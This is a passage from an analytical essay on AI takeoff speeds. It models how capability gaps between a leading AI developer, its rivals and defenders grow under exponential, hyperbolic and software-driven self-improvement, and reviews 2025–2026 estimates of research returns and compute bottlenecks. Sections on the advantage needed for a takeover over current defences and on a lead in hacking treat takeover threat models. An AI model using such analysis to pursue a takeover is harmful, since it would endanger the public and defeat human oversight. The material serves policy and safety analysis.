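Growth can also be *hyperbolic*, meaning the growth rate itself rises so fast that the curve would reach infinity on a finite date. No real process gets that far, but AI that improves its own research could follow such a curve for a while. In the simplest version, ability is proportional to 1/*T*, where *T* is the time the leader has left before this blow-up point. The follower has *T* + *L* left, so the gap is (*T* + *L*)/*T*. If *L* is half a year, the gap is 1.1 when the leader is five years from the blow-up point, 2 at six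 months and about 11 at 18 days.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies an equation of this form to whole economies. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow at the same exponential rate, that ratio stays the same. Under hyperbolic growth, the larger economy grows faster, so its share keeps rising. Suppose a leader starts 10% ahead of a follower and is ten years from its blow-up point. The follower will reach its own blow-up point a year after the leader. After nine years the leader is twice as large as the follower, and about eleven months later it is eleven times as large, although the follower has stayed exactly one year behind.

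Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, drew the same distinction in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that exponential growth preserves existing ratios of power and faster-than-exponential growth widens them. He considered a sudden step the worst case, because whoever found some "magic leap" first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a stronger view, held by people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world. On this view, once AI systems do AI research by themselves, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The formulas support this only in part. The ratio grows if progress is faster than exponential and nothing is shared, but it stays constant under exponential growth, and the time lead doesn't lengthen in either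 case. Whether a growing ratio becomes insurmountable depends on how long the acceleration lasts and how large an advantage a takeover requires.

All these numbers are illustrations. If the sixfold growth is in training efficiency, a gap of 2.4 means that the leader can train an equally good system with 1/2.4 of the compute, so a follower with 2.4 times as many chips could make up the difference. A gap of 7,800 in training efficiency doesn't make the leader 7,800 times as powerful. In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considered a case in which six months of very rapid software progress multiplied a developer's effective compute about a million-fold. He guessed that this might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. That is an enormous advantage in research, but turning it into weapons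 or control over territory takes further steps, each with its own delays.

### Whether followers speed up too

Whether the gap is 7,800 or 2.4 depends on whether copying accelerates along with discovery. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson calls faster copying the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Otherwise, its companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, because most of the factories, machines and workers that make those services valuable are in other countries. For example, American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany.

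Kokotajlo disagreed in the discussion under the essay. He argued that if one country progresses at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere still need about as long as before to take apart a new product and learn how to make it, and by then it is obsolete. He added that spying would become harder once AI systems had replaced the people who know the secrets. Davidson replied that if AI makes designing a technology 100 times faster, it should speed up copying as much, and copying is easier because the copier starts with clues.

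They were imagining different followers. Davidson was picturing countries with AI nearly as good as the leader's, and Kokotajlo a world in which nobody else had superintelligence yet. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost 100-fold if followers had similar AI. Davidson accepted that followers restricted to six-month-old AI might be too slow during a very fast software takeoff, though they could catch up afterwards if rebuilding the physical economy took many more years. The question is partly circular, because followers can keep the capability gap small if they have good AI to copy with, which they have if the gap is already small. Followers that start close to the leader may therefore stay close, while those that have fallen well behind may no longer have AI good enough to catch up.

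Followers can keep up partly by using the leader's own products. Suppose a company uses each model to help build the next, then sells access to its third. A rival can use that model to build a fourth without having paid for the research behind the earlier ones. On this reasoning, a fast follower could even overtake the leader while spending far less. OpenAI says that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

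The leader can try to prevent this by keeping its best model for its own research and selling a weaker one, by selling only narrow tools or finished products, or by limiting how much outsiders may use the model. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of some of its models so that competitors cannot train on it. A fast follower's time lag therefore depends partly on how long the leader withholds its best system. A company that holds a model back loses sales, but it may accept that if the model is worth more as a researcher than as a product. A rival that stole the trained model itself would wipe out much of the lead at once.

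The time lead can also change while both sides' abilities stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month by absorbing the leader's methods, and it adds slower research of its own. In the calibrated example, 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because there is less and less left to copy. If both sides pause, however, their stocks of chips keep growing, so a follower that secretly resumed research would move faster the longer the pause had lasted. After two years it would need only 5.7 months to catch up, even though the gap in ability had not changed. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the example shows how the time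 lead and the ability gap can diverge, not how long a real follower would need.

Openness also has a drawback for defenders. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asked when improvements in AI research set off further improvements faster than the remaining problems get harder. In a model with several developers, shared improvements can carry the whole field past that threshold even if no developer would pass it alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads to a further 0.7 units there and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory would sustain growth by itself, but together they turn every unit into 1.2. The time needed to build and deploy each new generation still limits the pace, since gains can multiply by no more than that factor in each cycle. Sharing research may thus shorten the time lead while raising the growth rate, and if it halves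 the lead and doubles the rate, the capability gap stays the same.

### An economic lead that feeds itself

So far the follower has been travelling the leader's path, but it may instead fall further behind, because it earns less and can therefore build less. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models this possibility. A *decisive economic advantage* exists when feedback makes an early lead grow until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. The term concerns resources and does not imply that the leader can or will use force.

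The model has two economic blocs and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. In its simplest form, leaving out temporary head starts, the central equation is:

change in the technology gap = *λ* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

The gaps are logarithms of ratios. If *λ* is negative, imitation closes the technology gap; if it is positive, the gap grows because better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The factor *β* represents what a bloc learns by using AI widely, and *ρ* is the strength with which better technology leads to wider use. Hardware limits how much AI a bloc can run, and the richer bloc can afford to build more hardware.

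There are three routes to dominance. The first is a positive *λ*, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The second, a "deployment flywheel", doesn't need this self-improvement. Use improves the technology, better technology encourages more use, and the lead grows if *β* × *ρ* exceeds the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would otherwise close. If each gap tends to close at 20% a year, that product is 0.04, so values of 0.25 for both *β* and *ρ* are enough. The third is hardware investment, in which the leader's higher income pays for more data centres, allowing more deployment, which improves its technology and raises its income again.

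Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a 20-year period, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Depending on the head start and how fast investment responded, 20% to 24% of the runs were stable, so the lead eventually faded. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% with a 24-month head start and fast investment. A longer head start made the divergence more extreme but hardly changed how often it occurred. In many of the other diverging runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower by year 20.

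Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 1,942 involved a positive *λ*, 80 came from the hardware loop, and two came from the deployment flywheel. The self-reinforcing cases took about ten years on average to reach the gap and were hard to stop. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich, then restricted the leader's access to chips and its ability to expand. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 6.2% of those with one. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting forcefully later.

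Sytsma describes these results as a map of possible regimes rather than a forecast, and the percentages are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew *λ* evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so in five-eighths of the draws the technology gap was self-reinforcing from the start, and any positive value is enough to make the model diverge. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the choice of range. The top of that range comes from estimates of a software intelligence explosion and assumptions about how much of the speedup the leader would keep to itself. The model also leaves out alliances and political responses, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and always obeys its owners.

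The model mainly casts doubt on the second premise of the crowded-world argument, that several developers stay close to the front. But even when a lead reinforces itself in the model, it typically takes about a decade to become extreme. Other developers fall behind over years, which gives other countries much longer to react than they would have if one AI suddenly pulled far ahead.

### Adding the time that defences take

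Defences lag further behind the leader than rival AI does, because hardening takes time. If hardening takes *H*, and the defenders rely on AI that is *L* behind the leader's, the defences in use today reflect what the leader could do *L* + *H* ago. The gap that matters in an attack is the growth in the leader's capabilities over that whole period.

With *L* at six months, *H* at one year and sixfold growth a year, the gap between the leader and the defences is a factor of 6^1.5, or about 15. If growth is twice as fast, the gap is 6^3, or 216. The table compares these gaps with the gap between the leader and its rival alone.

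| Growth in ability | Gap to the rival's AI (*L* = 0.5 years) | Gap to the defences in use (*L* + *H* = 1.5 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 2.4 | 15 |
| Twice that pace | 6 | 216 |
| Hyperbolic, 5 years before the blow-up point | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Hyperbolic, 6 months before | 2 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic, 18 days before | 11 | 31 |

Close rivals are therefore not enough to keep the gap small. Even if the leader sold its best model to every defender on the day it was ready, so that *L* was zero, a hardening time of one year would leave a sixfold gap at the slower exponential pace and a 36-fold gap at the faster one. Shortening the hardening time helps defenders exactly as much as shortening the time lead by the same amount. The gap does not widen if AI speeds up installing defences as much as it speeds up research, but it can become very large, even with a rival close behind, if AI speeds up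 research alone.

Gan's model of a pause agreement has a similar term. A country can respond to a rival's secret advance only within the rival's catch-up time, minus the time its own response takes. In the worked example, a pause can hold until month 18.9 if the response is immediate, but only until month 10.9 if it takes two months. These dates depend on assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, but they show how a short delay can use up much of the available time.

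Let *M* be the advantage over current defences that an AI would need for a takeover. The crowded-world argument holds as long as ability grows by less than a factor of *M* during the time lead *L* plus the hardening time *H*. If *M* is 100 and ability grows sixfold a year, *L* + *H* can be up to about two years and seven months. At ten times that pace, the limit is about three months. If *M* is only 10, the limit at the slower pace is about 15 months, so the 18 months in the table would be too long.

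Under hyperbolic growth, the condition always fails if the growth continues for long enough. With *L* + *H* fixed at 18 months, it fails in the last two months before the blow-up point if *M* is 10, and in the last five or six days if *M* is 100. Real growth will hit some limit before the blow-up point. If ability has less than a factor of *M* left to grow before that limit, delay alone can never open a large enough gap, however fast the growth is near the end.

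Policies can slow growth or shorten the delays. "Plan A", which Kokotajlo's group proposed in 2026, would do both, according to the summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It would limit growth during *L* + *H* by prohibiting rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research. It would keep *L* short by publishing the research done at frontier data centres and letting companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. Kokotajlo said in 2021 that leads shrink automatically wherever progress is widely shared, and Plan A would establish that sharing by international agreement.

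The condition also determines how much continuity the argument needs. It does not separately require smooth progress, because a jump counts as growth that happens all at once, and even a perfectly smooth takeoff can fail the condition if it is fast enough. Suppose the leader makes a threefold jump that nobody else has yet copied, on top of sixfold annual growth. With *L* + *H* at 18 months, its advantage over existing defences rises from about 15 to 44, the same effect as another seven months of delay. The leader could make several such jumps and still fall short if a takeover requires an advantage of 1,000, but one would be enough if it requires 20.

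Nobody has measured *M*, and it is unlikely to be a single number. An attacker may need a huge advantage to defeat a well-run army and very little to break into a neglected water company. It also matters which quantity is growing, since a large gain in training efficiency may bring a small gain in the skills a takeover would use, or the reverse. The formulas cannot settle whether the real world meets the condition, but they reduce the question to quantities people can look for evidence on: the pace of growth, the delays of rivals and defenders, and the advantage an attacker gets from a given lead.

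## Growth models of AI that improves its own software

The most likely cause of a takeoff ten times faster than today's progress, or of a hyperbolic one, is AI that does AI research. New chip factories take years to build, but a developer can install better software on the chips it already owns. If AI improves algorithms while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed, and progress keeps accelerating as a result, this is called a *software-driven speedup* or a software intelligence explosion. It threatens the crowded-world argument because the whole process could happen inside one company.

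### How better software produces more researchers

Software here means everything in an AI system except the chips: the structure of the network, the training method, the choice of data and the programs that let a model use tools. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe what could happen once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that this number was probably hundreds of thousands for a leading 2025 model and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The copies then look for better software. Some of their discoveries let the same chips run more copies and others make each copy a better researcher, so both kinds strengthen the workforce that looks for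 the next improvement.

But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson use imaginary AIs that each write one research paper a month to illustrate how the two effects compete. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the chips that ran one AI can run two. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months for it, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If the work instead rises by only half each time, from two papers to three and then four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so something has to interrupt it.

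Neither case involves a jump. Eth and Davidson point out that their argument assumes only that ordinary improvements feed back into research, so a takeoff of this kind could be both fast and continuous.

The acceleration might also start slowly. The first AI able to do the whole job may have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the required thinking time to fall quickly, and guess that software efficiency might then double every one or two months instead of about every six.

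### The growth equation

Most models of this process use an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on innovation. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software and *R* for research effort:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The constant *δ* only sets the units. The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. If *β* is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once software has doubled in efficiency.

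While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as developers can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, the exponent is positive and every improvement makes the next one come faster. The ratio *λ*/*β*, written *r*, is then above 1. This ratio is known as the *returns to software research*, and it is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, *r* is 1.6, and each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate by 23%. With *β* at 1 instead, *r* is 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%. In the example with research papers, *r* is about 0.6 in the version that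 slows down and 1.7 in the one that accelerates.

Eth and Davidson calculate doubling times for software progress, assuming that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At an *r* of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. At an *r* of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even at this slowing pace, software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the yearly improvement of leading systems in 2025 from software and hardware together. If the first doubling took only three days and *r* were 0.9, the first year would bring about five years of progress at the 2025 rate. With an *r* below 1, progress therefore can't keep accelerating, but it can still be very fast for a short time.

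### When experiments run short

The equation so far treats thinking as the only input to research. AI researchers also run experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many at once. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights it reads:

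*R* = (½ *T*^*s* + ½ *C*^*s*)^(1/*s*), where *s* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *T* is the amount of thinking and *C* is the number of chips available for experiments. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *T* × *C*.

If the chips stay at 1 and only the thinking grows, the formula simplifies to 2*T*/(*T* + 1) at an elasticity of 0.5. Ten times the thinking then multiplies research output by 1.8, and no amount of thinking can more than double it. At an elasticity of 1, ten times the thinking multiplies output by 3.2, and more thinking can increase output without limit.

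| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

Any elasticity below 1 eventually stops the acceleration, because the gains from extra thinking run out while ideas keep getting harder to find. At 0.9, though, the limit on those gains is so high that a great deal could happen before the acceleration stops. At exactly 1, research output rises only with the square root of the amount of thinking, so the exponent in the growth equation becomes *λ*/2 − *β*, and *r* has to exceed 2 instead of 1 for growth to accelerate.

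All of this assumes that each experiment keeps needing the same number of chips. If better software reduces that number, *C* in effect grows along with *T*. If it grows just as fast, the ceiling rises at the same rate and the original condition, *r* above 1, applies again. Eth and Davidson rely on this when they conclude that a shortage of chips would slow a software-driven speedup without necessarily preventing it. They respond similarly to the objection that training each new generation could take months, noting that more efficient algorithms have also shortened training runs. This reasoning fails if researchers can test new ideas only at close to the scale of the largest systems, because experiments would then grow as those systems do. Estimates of the elasticity conflict, and they depend heavily on whether experiments need fewer chips as software improves or must grow with the largest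 systems.

### From Davidson's 2023 model to the estimates of 2026

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), combined the feedback from automated research with investment and chip production in one simulation with sixteen main parameters. As a rough illustration, suppose that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of software every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and that a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AI matches people at every cognitive task. That doubling would take 4 million researcher-years. The chips that trained such an AI could run perhaps 100 million copies on a tenth of their capacity, and Davidson estimated that these copies would complete the doubling in about a month.

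Davidson assumed an elasticity of about two-thirds for bottlenecks in research. In his central scenario, AI took about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and another one to twelve months to become far superhuman. The explosive phase persisted under most settings, but disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing, if bottlenecks were very tight, or if many parameters took conservative values together. Davidson guessed that investment in AI would surge around 2034, but it surged about a decade earlier.

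Two models from the autumn of 2026 use data on AI that already helps with research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a gain in AI ability must raise research effort before progress can accelerate without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how strongly ability responds to more efficient algorithms. They put this at 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for AI models. The third is how strongly research effort responds to ability, which must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point on the index. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one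 point above Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was doubtful. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still because the survey answers are probably too high. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was growing. If the whole gain had come in the last ten points, it would have been about 15% a point. The calculation is therefore good evidence that the feedback could not sustain itself over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about whether it could by the end.

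In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) criticizes the equation above for treating research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can support.

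Both have to improve quickly. Without capability, the tasks that only people can do hold everything up. If unlimited AI labour did every automated task, research output could still not exceed

*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

where *L* is the output of the human researchers working alone, *α* is the automated share, and *σ* is now the elasticity between research tasks. At Tadepalli's central value for *σ*, 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most about six times the output and automating 90% at most about 370 times, since people can concentrate on whatever remains. Without efficiency, a fixed population of AI researchers spreads itself ever more thinly over a growing list of tasks.

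Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of task that AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. The resulting returns, which correspond to *r* and must exceed 1, are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency is the likely bottleneck because its return is barely above 1. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. That share was zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest progress in efficiency and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

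Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out the chips that experiments use, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. But it also treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best people as only more efficient, and assumes AI never fully automates research, so it could miss some routes to an explosion. Both 2026 papers place AI research close enough to the threshold that a modest change in the data would reverse the answer. The omission of experiment chips matters most for the crowded-world argument, because a shortage of experiments would let rivals with more chips keep up.

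### Rivals with more chips

Suppose a leading developer has one unit of chips for experiments and, thanks to a secret improvement, 100 units of thinking. Its rivals lack the improvement and have three units of each between them. At an elasticity of 0.5, the constant-elasticity formula gives the leader a research output of about 2 and the rivals 3, if the rivals share their results. A further hundredfold increase in the leader's thinking would add 1% to its output. At an elasticity of 1, the leader's output is 10 and the rivals' is still 3, and another hundredfold increase in the leader's thinking would raise its output to 100.

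If computing power limits progress, rivals who together own more chips can keep pace with a developer that has much better AI researchers. To pull ahead, the leader would need more chips than they have. Data centres are large and slow to build, and outsiders can see them going up. Local opposition can also stop them. Cunningham and colleagues report that it ended at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. If software limits progress, the leader needs nothing from outside, and a hidden improvement compounds within the company. Eth and Davidson note that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips, and that in a software-driven speedup regulators would also have to monitor work inside companies' laboratories.

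The rivals' chips may not protect them, for three reasons. First, their chips add up only if the rivals share what they learn. Three separate companies with one unit of each input would each have an output of 1, half the leader's, and would slowly fall behind. Second, the secret improvement might also reduce the number of chips that experiments need. If the leader's experiments needed only a tenth of the chips, its output at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 2 to 18, well above the rivals' combined 3. Third, a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their models but expect it to be slower than the software loop.

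Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many of the best algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, which favours the owners of chips. In an extreme version, ability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithm quality. A leader with algorithms rated 10 but training compute of 3 would then reach 3 × 3 = 9, the same as with algorithms rated 3. A rival with 5 of each would reach 5 × 5 = 25. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found mainly this kind of improvement because their training runs kept growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look for improvements that suit small runs, and might find them.

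Chips still matter when progress comes from software, because the AI systems doing the research run on chips. In the accelerating case of Eth and Davidson's example, a leader that has completed the first two-month doubling is six months from the point where the series ends. A rival just starting the same series with the same number of chips is eight months from that point and stays two months behind. If the rival has twice as many chips, it can run twice as many AI researchers and finish in half the time, so it needs only four months and overtakes the leader. But three rivals that each have as many chips as the leader, and keep their work secret from one another, all stay two months behind. Several medium-sized competitors are therefore a weaker check on the leader than one large competitor or a coalition that pools its research.

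Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, reach a similar conclusion about whole economies. They distinguish acceleration through software alone, through software and chip design, and through software, chip design and chip production, which they call "full-stack". A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country. A full-stack explosion would spread power over many countries and industries, because many would have to take part.

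### Leaks, copying and limits

A competitor can obtain a secret algorithm more easily than a data centre, because the algorithm may fit in a short document. The competitor can then use it immediately on chips it already has. If it has more chips than the leader, the leader could lose its position after a single leak, though leaks may become rarer once AI systems do most of the research.

Copying the leader's software after a fixed delay helps a competitor less and less as progress accelerates. In the accelerating example, suppose a competitor always has the software the leader had a month earlier. The leader's software is 1.7 times as efficient as the competitor's with four months left before the series ends, and about 320 times as efficient with three days left.

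Diminishing returns can shrink a lead gained in a burst of progress. Suppose *r* is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and a follower with the same chips begins the same process six months after the leader. When the follower starts, the leader's software is about 13 times as efficient. Six months later the ratio is between 3 and 4, because the leader's software now takes longer to double than the follower's. In a case like this, the dangerous period comes early, and the leader's advantage over defenders who survive it shrinks.

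Some evidence suggests that AI working alone already runs into such limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result comes from one small model and a single agent run, and it applies to the AI systems of mid-2026.

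AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each take half the computing power and AI can improve only one, even infinite improvement saves at most half the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such partial gains to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI begins to help with the rest. They also think acceleration is more likely in narrow skills than in broad ones, particularly where a computer can check the results, as in programming and mathematics. A developer could then be far ahead in designing algorithms but only a little ahead in running a business or a military campaign. The developer's lead could also be large in hacking, because an attacker can usually check whether a break-in has worked.

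Physical limits end every version of the process, since a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. Once the leader reaches the limit, a follower reaches it too after its usual delay and the gap closes, unless the leader has used its advantage in the meantime. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated it partly by asking people how much more efficient software could become than the human brain. Replying to a critic, they accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulation, and that a wider range would give more weight to very dramatic explosions.

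### Forecasts of the speedup

MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the world will make three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. He puts the probability of a much larger software explosion at 10% to 20%. Cunningham and colleagues report that METR asked forecasters in August 2025 how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among people with an exceptional forecasting record. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even with such automation, diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent a software explosion.

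Even MacAskill's central estimate, three to five years of AI progress in one year, would make it hard for other developers to stay close to the leader. A developer six months behind would be missing one and a half to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If ability now grows sixfold a year, the leader's AI would be 15 to 90 times as capable as the follower's, compared with 2.4 times without the speedup. In the less likely case of ten years of progress in one, followers would have to cut their delay from six months to less than two to keep the gap at 15 times.

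## Estimates of whether computing power limits AI research

Rivals with more chips can keep up with a leader that has better AI researchers only if extra thinking is a poor replacement for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of how easily one can replace the other, known as the elasticity of substitution, using data on leading AI companies. They got two estimates, one implying that a software-driven speedup could continue on a fixed stock of chips and the other that it would stop almost at once.

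### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so a company that can easily substitute it for researchers should have shifted heavily towards it. If compute per employee rises by 2% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, the elasticity of substitution is 2. If the company needs people and compute in fixed proportions, the ratio doesn't change with prices and the elasticity is zero.

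Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. For DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, they divided total spending on staff by headcount to get average pay. They filled in the other wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price per operation of the chips each company was probably using.

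The weakest figure is research compute, which the companies don't publish. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore set research compute at a third of estimated training compute for every company and year.

They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted compute directly. In the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, ten times the thinking would then multiply research output by 4.6 with no extra chips, and further thinking could raise output without limit. In the alternative version, they counted how many experiments a company could run, assuming that researchers must test ideas at close to the scale of the largest models. They calculated this number by dividing the company's research compute by its training compute. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible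 in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

| Data or method | Compute counted directly | Compute counted in frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
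| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. The 0.89 result is an exception, because any value below 1 eventually stops acceleration. At 0.89, the ceiling would still be high, about 300 times the original research output.

### Why the two estimates disagree

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much research compute while keeping the same number of researchers. Compute per researcher has risen 100-fold while its relative price has fallen tenfold, so the elasticity measured in raw compute is 2. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 100-fold. The company can then run the same number of frontier-scale experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much, because it needs 100 times the compute at a tenth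 of the price. If the elasticity is measured in these experiments, the same purchases give a value of zero, because the number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed despite the tenfold price rise.

Neither version is safe to rely on. If counting compute directly were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The version that counts experiments has worse data. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, which makes each company's supply of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

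Neither number comes from data on the kind of substitution a software-driven speedup would require. From 2014 to 2024, chips became cheaper, which gave companies a reason to use more of them per person. In a software-driven speedup, cognitive work would become cheaper and would have to replace chips. The formula treats this as the same process in reverse, but the data don't test whether it is.

The paper does establish that what matters most is how well researchers can predict the results of large training runs from small ones. If they can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth as large, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. That alone doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the small runs still have to grow along with the large ones. The bottleneck eases only if people or AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating.

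### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether progress can accelerate on fixed chips depends on the elasticity and on *r*, the returns to software research. Even if experiments are never in short supply, *r* has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) reviews the evidence on both. Chan and Winter's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

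For *r* they rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three fields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues also calculated how fast progress would accelerate after full automation if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed it. Averaged over the three fields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

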